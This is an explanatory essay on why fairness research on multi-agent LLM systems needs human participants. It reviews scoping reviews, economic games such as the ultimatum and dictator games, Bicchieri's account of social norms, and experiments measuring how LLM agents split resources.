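# Why fairness research on multi-agent AI systems needs human participants

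## Agent-only fairness experiments and the case against relying on them

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents bargain, deliberate or divide work, with or without people taking part. An agent here is a program that takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out with some independence. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

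A company hiring for one job might give 300 applications to four agents. One extracts the qualifications from each CV, another scores them, a third compares the scores of men and women, and the last writes to the applicants. The scoring agent has instructions to reward long experience and the comparing agent has instructions to even out the shortlist, so who gets an interview depends on how the two agents reconcile these goals. Allmendinger, Deck and Müller (2026) point out in *Where Are the Humans?* that such a system can produce unfair outcomes even if the model behind each agent behaves fairly on its own.

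When AI agents help with hiring, the recruiter who instructs them is a user, the lawyer who checks the shortlist for discrimination is an auditor, and the applicants are affected parties, who bear the consequences of the decisions whether or not they use the system. Much of the research on fairness in multi-agent AI leaves all of these people out. In an agent-only experiment, every participant is an AI agent, and people act only as designers or experimenters. The agents often play a formal game, with fixed players, moves and payoffs, of a kind that economists devised for human subjects. Critics argue that such games cannot show how fairness norms work once people use the system, check it or live with its decisions.

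### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives 10 points, decides how many to give to a second player, and keeps the rest. The second player has no move and so cannot retaliate, which is why economists read the gift as a fairly pure sign of goodwill, as *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains.

The ultimatum game adds a second player's choice to accept or reject the offer. Suppose a proposer offers 2 of the 10 points. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 8 and the responder gets 2; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about points would accept any offer above zero.

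In the third-party punishment game, a dictator splits 10 points while an onlooker holds 5. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, each point the onlooker spends takes 3 from the dictator, so if the dictator keeps 9 and the onlooker spends 2, both end with 3. The effect of each point spent varies between laboratories. In *Punishing the individual or the group for norm violation*, one point removes 30 per cent of the dictator's holding.

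In a common-resource game, several players draw on a stock that regrows. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a fishing version for LLM agents in *Cooperate or Collapse*. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of the month doubles, up to that limit. If five fishers take 10 tons each, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, but if they take 12 tons each, the remaining 40 grow back to only 80.

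Fairness researchers adopted such games because people seldom play them just to maximise their points. In *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games in two villages on Yasawa Island, Fiji, in 2003, and with students at Emory University in Atlanta. Average ultimatum offers were nearly the same, at 39 per cent of the stake in the villages and 41 per cent among the students. But every student would have rejected an offer of nothing, compared with only 29 per cent of the villagers. Some villagers, but no students, also rejected offers of more than half. The Henrichs interviewed the players afterwards about their emotions and how they had understood the game.

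When AI agents play, the experimenter still needs some way to score the result. Piatti and colleagues score equality with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Let Rᵢ be the total catch of fisher i, and n the number of fishers. Then

equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ)

If five fishers have 10 tons each, the score is 1. If one fisher takes all 50 tons, the differences add up to 400, the denominator is 500, and the score falls to 1 − 400/500 = 0.2. This score measures formal fairness, which is fairness calculated by applying a formula to outcomes or decisions. Perceived fairness is how fair the people concerned judge a process or outcome to be, and a simulation with only AI agents has no such people to ask. Using the score also assumes that equal shares are fair. Allmendinger and colleagues note that studies tend to leave this egalitarian assumption unstated, although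 a libertarian would accept large inequalities that resulted from voluntary exchange.

### What the scoping review found

Allmendinger and colleagues carried out a scoping review, a survey that maps a young literature without pooling its results, to find out how researchers define fairness in multi-agent AI, build it in and test for it. They searched the Scopus database and a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review) for texts that combined terms for fairness or ethics, for multi-agent or "agentic" systems, and for LLMs or AI. To be included, a paper had to deal with fairness norms in a multi-agent system that runs on LLMs. The search, as of January 2025, returned 455 records, of which 20 survived screening. Following citations backwards and forwards produced another 78 records, of which 3 qualified, bringing the total to 23 papers from 533 records.

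The reviewers compared the 23 papers and coded them along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness concept | Whether the paper ties fairness to a moral or political theory | Normatively grounded; simplistic |
| Method | How the researchers evaluated fairness | Output analysis; questions and answers; formal games; human evaluation; unclear |
| Fairness inception | How fairness gets into the system | A request in the prompt; roles for several agents; training of the underlying model; fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) |
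| Objective | What the paper sets out to do (more than one value allowed) | Document; examine; improve |
| Autonomy | Who acts in the system | AI agents only; people and AI agents; people only |

The reviewers drew five types of study from the combinations that recurred. In "normative delegation", an agent decides what fairness means, and so in effect does the company that trained the model. Their example is a system by Mushtaq and colleagues in which one of ten agents assesses student engineering projects as an expert in ethics, without any specification of which ethics. "Fairness facade" covers papers that add fairness at the end, through a line in the prompt or an agreeable personality for an agent. "Fairness schooling" instead builds a stated conception of fairness into the model during development. The reviewers found one theoretically grounded case, by Tennant and colleagues, who fine-tuned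 a small model on rewards derived from moral philosophy. "Fairness effectiveness" covers work that measures whether an intervention makes a system fairer. In "petri dish fairness", AI agents interact with one another in a laboratory with no human stakeholder present. The types overlap, and the reviewers use the same negotiation study as an example of both fairness facade and petri dish fairness.

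Of the 23 papers, 17 report some result on fairness or ethics. Five evaluate it with formal games, five with questions that have preset answers, three by analysing the agents' output and two by human evaluation. In the other two, the method is unclear. Some of the tests are very crude. Becker used a set of questions about whether figures such as Hitler, Stalin or Einstein make suitable role models for children. Cerqueira and colleagues rated a multi-agent system above a single agent partly because its answers were longer and used more ethical vocabulary.

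Of 15 laboratory experiments, 12 used only AI agents. Of all 23 papers, 4 covered people and AI agents together, 3 with experiments (presumably the remaining 3 of the 15) and 1 in theory only. Human evaluation, which appeared only twice, is a weaker form of involvement than participation, because a person can grade a system's output without ever having used the system or stood to lose anything by it.

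### Petri dish fairness

The name comes from the petri dish, in which biologists grow a culture apart from any organism. Allmendinger and colleagues compare existing research with a list of eight things that people may want from a fair AI system, and they argue that agent-only designs cannot address two of them. The first is fairness with human oversight, which requires someone who is responsible for the decisions and able to step in. An experiment without such a person provides no information about how well they would oversee the system. The second is perceived fairness, which requires a person to perceive the system as fair or unfair.

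They make two further criticisms of formal games. The first is that researchers who study fairness norms through games between agents assume, usually without saying so, that the agents will behave the same way in practical use. This assumption needs support, because people's behaviour in a given game can shift a good deal with context. The second is that researchers cannot tell from an agent's strategy alone why the agent chose it. A move that costs the agent money might come from a fairness norm, poor reasoning or something else.

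The reviewers suspect that researchers leave people out for convenience, since AI agents are easier to get than human subjects. In the fishing game, at least, there was no technical obstacle to including people. Piatti and colleagues write that their platform can take human players, and they call adding them "a promising next step".

The three critics do not object to agents playing games as such, and have run such a study themselves with one colleague. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a classic experiment in which groups of five students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew their own place in the distribution. Of 33 AI groups, 29 chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed floor, compared with 23 of the 34 human groups. Changing the language of the agents' role descriptions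 from English to Spanish cut the number choosing that principle from 30 of 34 groups to 17. The human groups gave the researchers a baseline for comparison, which a pure petri dish study lacks.

The review's conclusion is stronger than its evidence. It states that insights about fairness "run void" when human stakeholders are absent. Its counts show that people are mostly absent from the research, but sorting papers into categories cannot show that the findings would have been different with people present. Elsewhere the review uses the more careful word "conjecture" for its claim that people need to be built into the research design.

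### How far to trust the counts

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their material. The main search dates from January 2025, which is old for such a fast-moving field, and 20 of the 23 papers came from the preprint server. By March 2026 eight of those 20 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, four of them as conference posters. In many of the papers fairness is a side issue. The reviewers left out industry reports, and they warn that their analysis is qualitative and that its counts are not quantitative evidence. With only 15 experiments, reclassifying one paper would change the agent-only share by almost seven percentage points. The count of 12 in 15 therefore supports saying that these experiments are mostly run without people, but not that 80 per cent of the field's are.

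The review also cites two studies as examples of the ultimatum game, though neither quite is one. In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) had agents trade offers for up to six rounds over $100 or a pile of fruit, so agents lost the money only if the last offer was refused. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two AI firms choose how much to produce for a shared market, which involves no ultimatum. Both studies used only AI agents, so the review is still right to count them as agent-only, but the papers themselves are a better guide to what the agents did and what they might have meant by it.

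A second review, with a later search, allows a partial check. In *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering*, Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif (2026) did a rapid review, a format that trades completeness for speed. On 15 November 2025 they searched three databases, kept the 100 most relevant hits from each, added 50 from a narrower search, and screened these 350 records down to 18 studies. Nine studies treat fairness as reducing social bias, most often by gender or race. Five treat it as part of ethical and trustworthy AI, and four examine interactions between agents, such as a group's majority gradually silencing a minority view.

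Yang-Smith and colleagues sort the measurements in these studies into four categories:

- scores on bias benchmarks;
- gaps between demographic groups;
- measures of group behaviour, such as conformity;
- conceptual discussion, often without any defined metric.

Six of the 18 studies are classified only as conceptual discussion. None of the four categories covers judgements by users or people affected by the system, and in some studies an LLM does the scoring. The reviewers also criticize simplified environments and fixes that nobody has tested under practical constraints, including the need for human oversight.

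This fits the earlier picture, with two reservations. Yang-Smith and colleagues did not code who took part in each study, so the missing category for human judgement is only indirect evidence and cannot replace a count. Their search terms also pointed at software engineering, which brought in a rather different literature. Cerqueira and colleagues' system is in both reviews, but the fishing game, the six-round bargaining and the two-firm market are not among the 18. The later review therefore makes it more believable that measurement in this field still seldom involved people's judgements ten months after the first search, but it adds almost nothing on formal games. Yang-Smith and colleagues, too, describe their set as a sample and not a census, and the first author did most of the screening and coding.

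### The argument, step by step

Allmendinger and colleagues make their case in a few dense paragraphs without separating its parts. The version below separates them and adds premises from other research.

1. A fairness norm rests on shared expectations and not on behaviour alone. It is a shared rule about who owes what to whom, and a group keeps it up through what its members expect of one another. Not everyone accepts this: Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a purely behavioural definition that a group of AI agents could meet.

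2. Moves in a game do not show whether a norm produced them. A responder that turns down 2 points out of 10 may be upholding a rule about fair shares. It may also have misread the payoffs, or be reproducing a pattern from its training text, and the record of the game looks the same in each case.

3. AI agents do not judge fairness as people do. The support for this has to come from direct comparisons, such as the one in *Fair Like Us?* (2026) between LLMs' verdicts on ways of dividing goods and the verdicts of a human sample.

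4. People apply different standards when a machine decides. If so, even perfect knowledge of how people treat one another in the ultimatum game would not settle what they will accept from software, a question that *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* takes up with the dictator and ultimatum games.

5. Deployment gives people roles that the games leave out. Someone instructs the agents, someone checks them, and someone lives with the result. The onlooker in the third-party punishment game comes closest to an auditor, but she pays for each intervention out of her own points and has no duty to intervene at all.

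Therefore, agent-only games cannot establish how fairness norms operate in practice.

The premises about shared expectations and the ambiguity of moves concern what an experiment reveals about the agents inside it. The other three concern whether its findings carry over to a working system with people around it, which they may not even if everything inside the experiment is sound. Even if Anagnou and Salge are right that a group of AI agents can have norms in the full sense, a researcher could discover a real norm among hiring agents and still not know whether applicants would accept it or whether the company's lawyer would notice a breach. Similarly, a future model might judge every division of goods exactly as a human panel does. If people hold machines to a different standard, the model's verdicts would match what the panel thinks of people's decisions but might not predict what the panel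 would tolerate from the model.

This conclusion is about what agent-only experiments can establish. Agents may behave in deployment exactly as they did in the game, but the game alone is not sufficient evidence that they will. These experiments can still support findings about the agents themselves. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), for example, presents fairness in LLM systems as something that emerges from negotiation between agents and that no single agent possesses. That could be an entirely correct description of how the scoring agent and the comparing agent arrive at a shortlist, but the 300 applicants would still not have had a say in whether the shortlist was fair.

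## What a fairness norm is and whether AI agents alone can have one

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2005), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives an exact form to the idea that norms rest on shared expectations. Take a rule R, a population P, and a type of situation S in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P meet these conditions:

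1. They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
2. They prefer to follow R in S, on condition that
   - they believe enough others follow it, and
   - they believe enough others think they ought to follow it (and, for some people, that the others may punish or reward them).

Bicchieri calls the two beliefs empirical and normative expectations. In one of her examples, a person cutting a cake may be tempted to take a bigger slice if nobody is looking. If the person cuts equal slices because of a norm, she would no longer want to once she learned that others don't do the same, or don't expect it of her.

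A norm can exist without anyone visibly following it. The Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. Avoiding help for this reason makes sense only if they had a norm of returning favours.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how the conditional preference affects a player's choice. Two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player who wants only points defects whatever the other does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation, and whose two expectations hold, prefers getting 3 through mutual cooperation to getting 4 by cheating. But she also prefers mutual defection to being the only one who cooperates. Her best reply is therefore to do the same as the other player, so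 her choice depends on what she expects the other player to do.

Bicchieri rejects definitions based only on behaviour, because behaviour alone does not distinguish a shared standard of fairness from a common habit such as brushing one's teeth in the morning. But she does not require people to think about their expectations. People often follow norms automatically, and she draws on an account in which having a belief means being disposed to act in a certain way in the right circumstances.

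Bicchieri's definition of a norm does not exclude AI agents. An agent with no inner life could still meet it if its behavior changed in the right way when its information about the others changed. Norms do rest on expectations in Bicchieri's account, but this does not imply that agents alone cannot have them. To test for a norm, researchers have to vary what the agents expect and not just record how they behave.

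### Conventions, habits and metrics

Traders on a stock exchange floor follow a convention of signaling with their fingers how many shares they want. A trader who ignores it loses business, but nobody thinks she has wronged them. The signals serve her own interest, so the fact that others use them is reason enough for her to do the same. A fairness norm often requires people to give something up, so the normative expectation gives them a further reason to follow it.

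A personal preference does not depend on other people. Bicchieri would go on brushing her teeth if everyone else stopped, but she would not ask for a salary based on her education if she expected her co-workers to base theirs on seniority.

Whether a system satisfies a fairness metric does not depend on what anyone expects. Demographic parity, for example, in its usual form requires two groups to succeed at equal rates. A company that interviews 40 of 200 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants satisfies it, because it interviews 20 per cent of each group.

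La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt the idea to systems of agents. They compare agents that are alike in everything except a protected attribute, meaning one that should not put an agent at a disadvantage. Parity holds if

E(x) = E(y)

where E is the expected reward, x is any agent with the attribute, and y is any otherwise identical agent without it. In their example the agents are cars, and the protected attribute is having a human driver. AI-driven cars exchange data and find better routes, so parity fails, and a city might respond with lanes reserved for human drivers.

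La Malfa and colleagues measure how far a system is from parity by adding up E(x) − E(y) over all such pairs. These differences can cancel out. If the human driver does 2 points worse in one pair and 2 points better in another, the total is zero even though neither pair is at parity. Even if every pair were at parity, the drivers might still regard the reserved lanes as unfair.

This metric, like envy-freeness and proportionality for divided goods, measures distributive fairness, the fairness of outcomes. Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes two other kinds. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, particularly whether the rules are neutral and consistent. Interactional fairness concerns how the decision-maker treats people during the process, including whether the tone is respectful and the explanation is honest and adequate. An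 applicant might accept a rejection as the fair result of a fair procedure and still object to a curt letter that gives no reasons.

### Equal shares on instruction

In one condition of an experiment, Binkyte instructed an LLM agent to propose a 5:5 split of ten tokens, be dismissive and give no justification. The agent announced that each side would get 5 tokens and added, "End of discussion." The distribution is equal, but the agent proposed it because the instructions specified it, and in other conditions they specified a 7:3 split. The agent's expectations of its partner played no part in the choice.

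An agent instructed to split equally may still be following a norm, since parents teach children many norms by simply telling them. Whether it is following a norm or obeying an order depends on what it would do after learning that other agents keep whatever they can and think no worse of one another for it. If it would still split equally, it is obeying an order, and so is a whole population of agents with the same line in their prompts.

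### A convention nobody asked for

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can settle on a shared convention without instruction. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random, all running on the same model. In each pairing, both agents picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions and its score. The prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a population. Nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

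With each of the four models tested, the group still settled on a single letter. This happened by about round 15 with three of the models and later with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. When agents running on Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M, they initially chose M 51 per cent of the time. By their third interaction they chose it 56 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped, and groups tended to settle on M. The experimenters then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to make everyone else switch ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold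 of 25 per cent. All four models are now old, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current ones.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents organised themselves. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game in which the best move after a match is to repeat it. The agents may therefore have been reproducing descriptions of such games from their training texts. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation narrows an agent's options to the matched word after each success, which makes later matches on that word more likely.

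Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that knowing the best move for two players cannot explain agreement among 24. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, the group would have stayed divided. A minority also could not have converted agents that were only reproducing a known outcome. This is a good answer about the group's behavior, though training texts may still have shaped individual moves. Partly because of that risk, the experimenters chose a game with no predetermined right answer. When they informally tried the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

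On Bicchieri's account, whether the result counts even as a convention depends on what the agents expected. When asked whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always said one player. But an agent's recent partners were mostly different members of the group, so its guess about the next partner in effect tracked what the group was doing, and that may be enough for a convention.

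It is not a fairness norm, though. No agent had a reason to want a different letter than its partner did, and none could gain at its partner's expense, so the question of what they owed each other never arose.

### Punishment over a shared lake

That question does arise in the fishing game in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In each round, every agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock, and it has to eat a fixed amount. It then reads a summary of what a few other agents did and may punish one of them, which also lowers its own payoff. Finally, each agent proposes a rule in plain language, all the agents vote, and they all receive the winning rule word for word. The researchers withheld the payoff formula so that the agents could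 not simply recall a strategy from their training.

Gupta and colleagues ran seven models for up to 50 rounds, ten times per condition. A run ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved. With a fast-growing stock, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted all 50 rounds, while those on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. In further tests, the researchers removed voting and the chance to learn from more successful agents. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, and groups with only voting lasted 27.

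Most of Bicchieri's conditions have a counterpart here. The agents face a conflict of interest, know the rule, see some of what others do and risk punishment. But the experiment does not establish that their restraint depended on any of these conditions. Each agent had the winning rule in its prompt and may have followed it like any other instruction. Cooperation did suffer when the researchers switched punishment off, but they ran that test on simple rule-based agents. They left punishment on in all their tests with LLMs.

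It is also unclear how much the agents' rules had to do with fairness. Gupta and colleagues measured how long a group survived and how close its total catch came to the sustainable maximum. Both figures could stay the same even if one agent took most of the fish, as long as no agent starved.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents without LLMs whose conduct does depend on expectations. The agents gather apples beside a river that someone must keep clean, and one possible rule obliges them to pay the cleaner. Each agent assumes that the others share some set of rules and updates the probability of each candidate rule as it observes what they do. In one version, it follows a rule only if that probability passes a threshold. The groups maintained their rules even as newcomers replaced experienced agents.

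This is a working model of empirical expectations, and the rule about paying the cleaner is recognisably about fairness. But the agents have no normative expectations, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* as second-order beliefs. Here, those would be beliefs about what other agents think one ought to do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead lower each agent's utility by a fixed amount when it breaks a rule it believes in.

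### Fairness to whom?

Even if a group of agents had a norm about fair shares in Bicchieri's full sense, Allmendinger and colleagues argue that a meaningful evaluation would have to state precisely whom the fairness is for. Their argument rests on the idea that fairness is always fairness towards a person or in a person's eyes. An agent left with 2 of 10 tokens cannot miss the rest, so the split harms someone only if the tokens stand for a person's money or chances.

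Bicchieri writes that it is irrational to resent a malfunctioning computer, but reasonable to resent a seller who should have known about the defect and told us. Resentment presupposes that someone has failed to meet a legitimate expectation. If a chain of AI agents unfairly screens out an applicant, the applicant can resent the company, but hardly the agent that did the scoring.

The human-centred claim is persuasive about why unfairness matters, assuming that AI agents have no interests of their own, but less persuasive as a guide to what is worth studying. Binkyte imagines agents that distribute supplies after a disaster. The agent for one zone requests 70 per cent of the supplies without giving a reason, the agent for another zone refuses, and the relief effort stalls. Neither agent suffers, but people in both zones have to wait. If agents regularly reject unexplained requests, that matters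 to those people, and a researcher can discover it without asking them anything. Such patterns may not be visible in any single agent. In the experiment with letters, agents with no initial preference formed groups that had one.

### Fairness as a signal

Binkyte accepts that LLM agents have no experience of fairness, and proposes treating fairness between them as a signal that people can interpret. On this view, an agent is fair if it behaves as though it cared about justice, for instance by making a polite request and explaining it.

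In Binkyte's pilot, one agent proposed how to split ten tokens. A second agent rated the tone and the explanation from 1 to 5 and then accepted or refused. Binkyte varied the tone (respectful or dismissive), the justification (clear or vague), the split (5:5, 6:4 or 7:3) and the task (collaborative or competitive), and ran each of the 24 combinations five times, for a total of 120 negotiations.

The proposed split affected the second agent's decision most. The agent almost always refused 7:3. In the collaborative task, it mostly accepted 5:5 regardless of tone, but it accepted 6:4 only when the proposal was both respectful and well explained. It also refused some equal splits because of their tone, including the offer that ended with "End of discussion."

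Binkyte then fitted decision trees to see what predicted acceptance. In the collaborative task, the split had a weight of 0.70 and the respect rating had 0.30. In the competitive task, the split had a weight of 0.67 and the explanation rating had 0.33. Binkyte infers that tone matters more when agents cooperate and reasons matter more when they compete.

The prompts may explain much of this. Binkyte told the second agent to assess the justification and the tone, so it is unsurprising that both affected its decisions. In the competitive task, Binkyte also told it that any gain had to be "properly justified", which alone could account for the greater weight of explanations there. The trees classified every run correctly, but this is not hard with 60 runs per task and is weak evidence about new cases. Binkyte also calls the analysis exploratory.

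No person rated the messages, which is a bigger gap for a theory that treats fairness as a signal to people. Another LLM's rating only estimates whether people would find a message respectful. So Binkyte's approach gives agent-only experiments a purpose, but researchers who follow it still need human readers to check the ratings.

### What agents alone can settle

Agent-only experiments are the right tool for studying norms among agents for their own sake. They can establish whether a group has a norm, how many dissenters it takes to overturn it and how newcomers pick it up. The decisive test of whether agents have a norm would be easy to add to Gupta and colleagues' lake experiment. An experimenter could tell some agents that the others routinely exceed the agreed catch and tell other agents that nobody minds if they exceed it, while keeping the rule in every prompt. If all of them fished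 as before, they would be following an instruction. If both groups fished more, their behaviour would fit the conditional preference in Bicchieri's definition.

In Binkyte's view, studies of AI agents alone can also show how a change in wording affects what other agents accept, which is useful to anyone who has to keep a relief operation running.

Someone who holds the human-centred view can still learn about outcomes from agents. A company could give its four hiring agents invented CVs, check whether they invite equal shares of men and women, and see whether the result changes with a different model. This test would not show whether applicants think the company owes them equal shares. They might care more about equal treatment of similar CVs, or about getting a reason for a rejection. Researchers can measure these expectations by studying people, using tools such as the Krupka-Weber method,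 in which participants earn money for correctly guessing what others consider appropriate.

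## What an agent's moves in a game reveal about fairness

Researchers who run agent-only experiments usually have little evidence besides the agents' moves. Whether those moves reveal a fairness norm depends on what else could have produced them. In the ultimatum game, the first difficulty is that game theory is compatible with almost any outcome.

### Any split can be an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Suppose a responder accepts any offer of at least 5 points out of 10 and rejects anything lower. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly 5, since a higher offer gives points away and a lower one earns nothing. The responder can't do better either, because rejecting that offer would get her 0 instead of 5. The equal split is therefore an equilibrium.

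But the same reasoning works for any threshold t from 0 to 10. The proposer offers t and keeps 10 − t, and neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If t is 9, the proposer keeps only one point, but a lower offer would be rejected and leave them with none. There is even an equilibrium in which both players get nothing, because the responder rejects every offer and the proposer has no reason to offer more than 0.

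Most of these equilibria depend on threats that a responder who cared only about points would not carry out. A stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules out such threats by requiring each player to make the best choice at every stage the game could reach. If offers must be in whole points, the only equilibrium offers left are 0 and 1. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) compares this prediction with how people play. People offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average, and the most common offer is half.

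So the strict theory predicts something people don't do, and the looser theory allows too many equilibria to predict any particular one. If two AI agents settle on 5:5, they have reached one of those equilibria, but we can't tell from theory alone whether they were following a norm.

### Putting a number on the dislike of inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a way to explain human offers and rejections in 1999. In their model, people care about their own points but also dislike unequal outcomes. If player i gets xᵢ and the other player gets xⱼ, then player i's utility is

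Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here α measures how much the player minds having less than the other, and β how much she minds having more. The model assumes that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

A responder who is offered 2 out of 10 faces a gap of 6, because the proposer would keep 8. Accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her. Rejecting is worth 0, because both players would get nothing and there would be no gap. She therefore rejects the offer if α is above 1/3. She would reject an offer of 1 if α is above 1/8, and an offer of 4 if α is above 2.

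The formula also shows why generous offers are hard to interpret, since a purely self-interested proposer may offer nearly as much as one who dislikes being ahead. A proposer with a β of 0 cares only about her own points, but if she believes that the responder's α is 2, she will still offer 4 because she expects the responder to reject anything less. A proposer with a β above 1/2 dislikes being ahead enough to offer 5.

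Even a perfect fit to this formula would not establish a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because under the formula a responder with an α of 1/2 rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 regardless of what she thinks other people do or approve of.

The formula doesn't fit people perfectly, either. Multiplying every amount by 1,000 leaves the cut-off for rejecting a fifth of the money at 1/3, so the size of the stake should not matter. But *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes a 2011 experiment in villages in Northeast India in which responders became less likely to reject low offers as the stake rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The formula also implies that nobody rejects an offer of more than half, because β is below 1, yet some of the Yasawa villagers did.

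### Other causes of the same rejection

When the responder is an LLM, there are more explanations to consider. Each suggests a different change to the experiment.

| Possible cause of rejecting 2 out of 10 | Change to the experiment | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of having less | Keep the offer at 2, but let the proposer keep 2 instead of 8 | The agent accepts |
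| Fairness norm | Tell the agent that others accept such offers and think them proper | The agent accepts |
| Imitation of training text | Retell the game as an unfamiliar story with the same incentives | The rejections vanish or become erratic |
| Prompt wording | Rephrase the instructions and leave the payoffs alone | The decision changes with the phrasing |
| Error | Have the agent first work out what each choice pays | The agent gets the sums wrong, or accepts once it has them right |
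| Strategy | Compare a single round with repeated rounds against the same proposer | The agent rejects only if there are later rounds to influence |

No single row is decisive. An agent that accepts after reading that others accept might be following a norm, or it might be treating the remark as a hint about what the experimenter wants. Some causes can also operate together, since an LLM almost certainly learned any norm it follows during training. Still, an experiment that makes none of these changes can't tell the causes apart at all.

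### Changing the stake and the opponent

Araujo and Uhlig varied the stake, from $10 to $10,000, and who was playing. The model either played for itself or advised a person. Its opponent was described in the prompt as either a person or another AI, but no real person played on the other side. They ran each version 50 times on each of six models, starting a new conversation each time. They also used separate prompts to find the lowest share the models would accept as responder.

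| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with a $10 stake, Llama 3.3 gave away about 92 per cent when it played for itself and recommended giving about 20 per cent when it advised a person. Its average offer, which combines these two very different behaviours, looks the most human of the six models'.

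The prompt also affected the other models' offers. Calling the opponent a person instead of an AI raised DeepSeek's offers by 27 percentage points and lowered Gemma's by 24. Each tenfold increase in the stake lowered four models' offers by 5 to 13 points, raised Gemma's by 6 and made no difference to GPT-5 mini's.

A stable attitude to inequality is hard to find in these answers. The smallest Llama model demanded at least half in most versions, but accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI, and no single α describes both. DeepSeek was also inconsistent. When it advised a person who faced an AI, it suggested offers below the minimum that it demanded itself in the AI's position, so the person would have earned nothing by Araujo and Uhlig's calculation.

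Araujo and Uhlig also read the reasons the models gave. The models often cited fairness, but mostly as a way to get an offer accepted. Mistral, for instance, advised one user to keep $1 and hand $9 to an AI to be sure of getting something. Other reasons were wrong, such as an appeal to tit-for-tat in a one-round game.

They warn that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of how it arrived at its offer, so it is odd that they rely on these reasons to conclude that copying from the experimental literature played "little to no role". A model that copied a familiar answer could easily give a different reason for it. Retelling the game as an unfamiliar story would be a better test. They also suspect that the very generous offers come from training that rewards helpful and polite answers. That is plausible, but they did not compare models with and without such training. Five of the six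 models ran on an ordinary notebook computer, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### Does the agent notice the threat of rejection?

A proposer who worries about rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer. People respond strongly to this difference. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015), the same pool of people in London played both games, and 37 per cent gave nothing as dictators but only 3 per cent offered nothing as proposers.

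Polachek and colleagues ran this comparison on ten LLMs, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They adapted the instructions from the experiment in India, added a stake of 200,000 rupees and queried each model 150 times per condition. Only five models generally offered more in the ultimatum game, while the other five gave more when the other player could not refuse.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to grasp the strategic difference between the games. They offered less when the other player could reject the offer, which neither fairness nor self-interest would explain, so error or wording is the more likely cause. If the offers had been equal, the conclusion would have been too harsh, because an agent committed to equal shares would offer half in both games.

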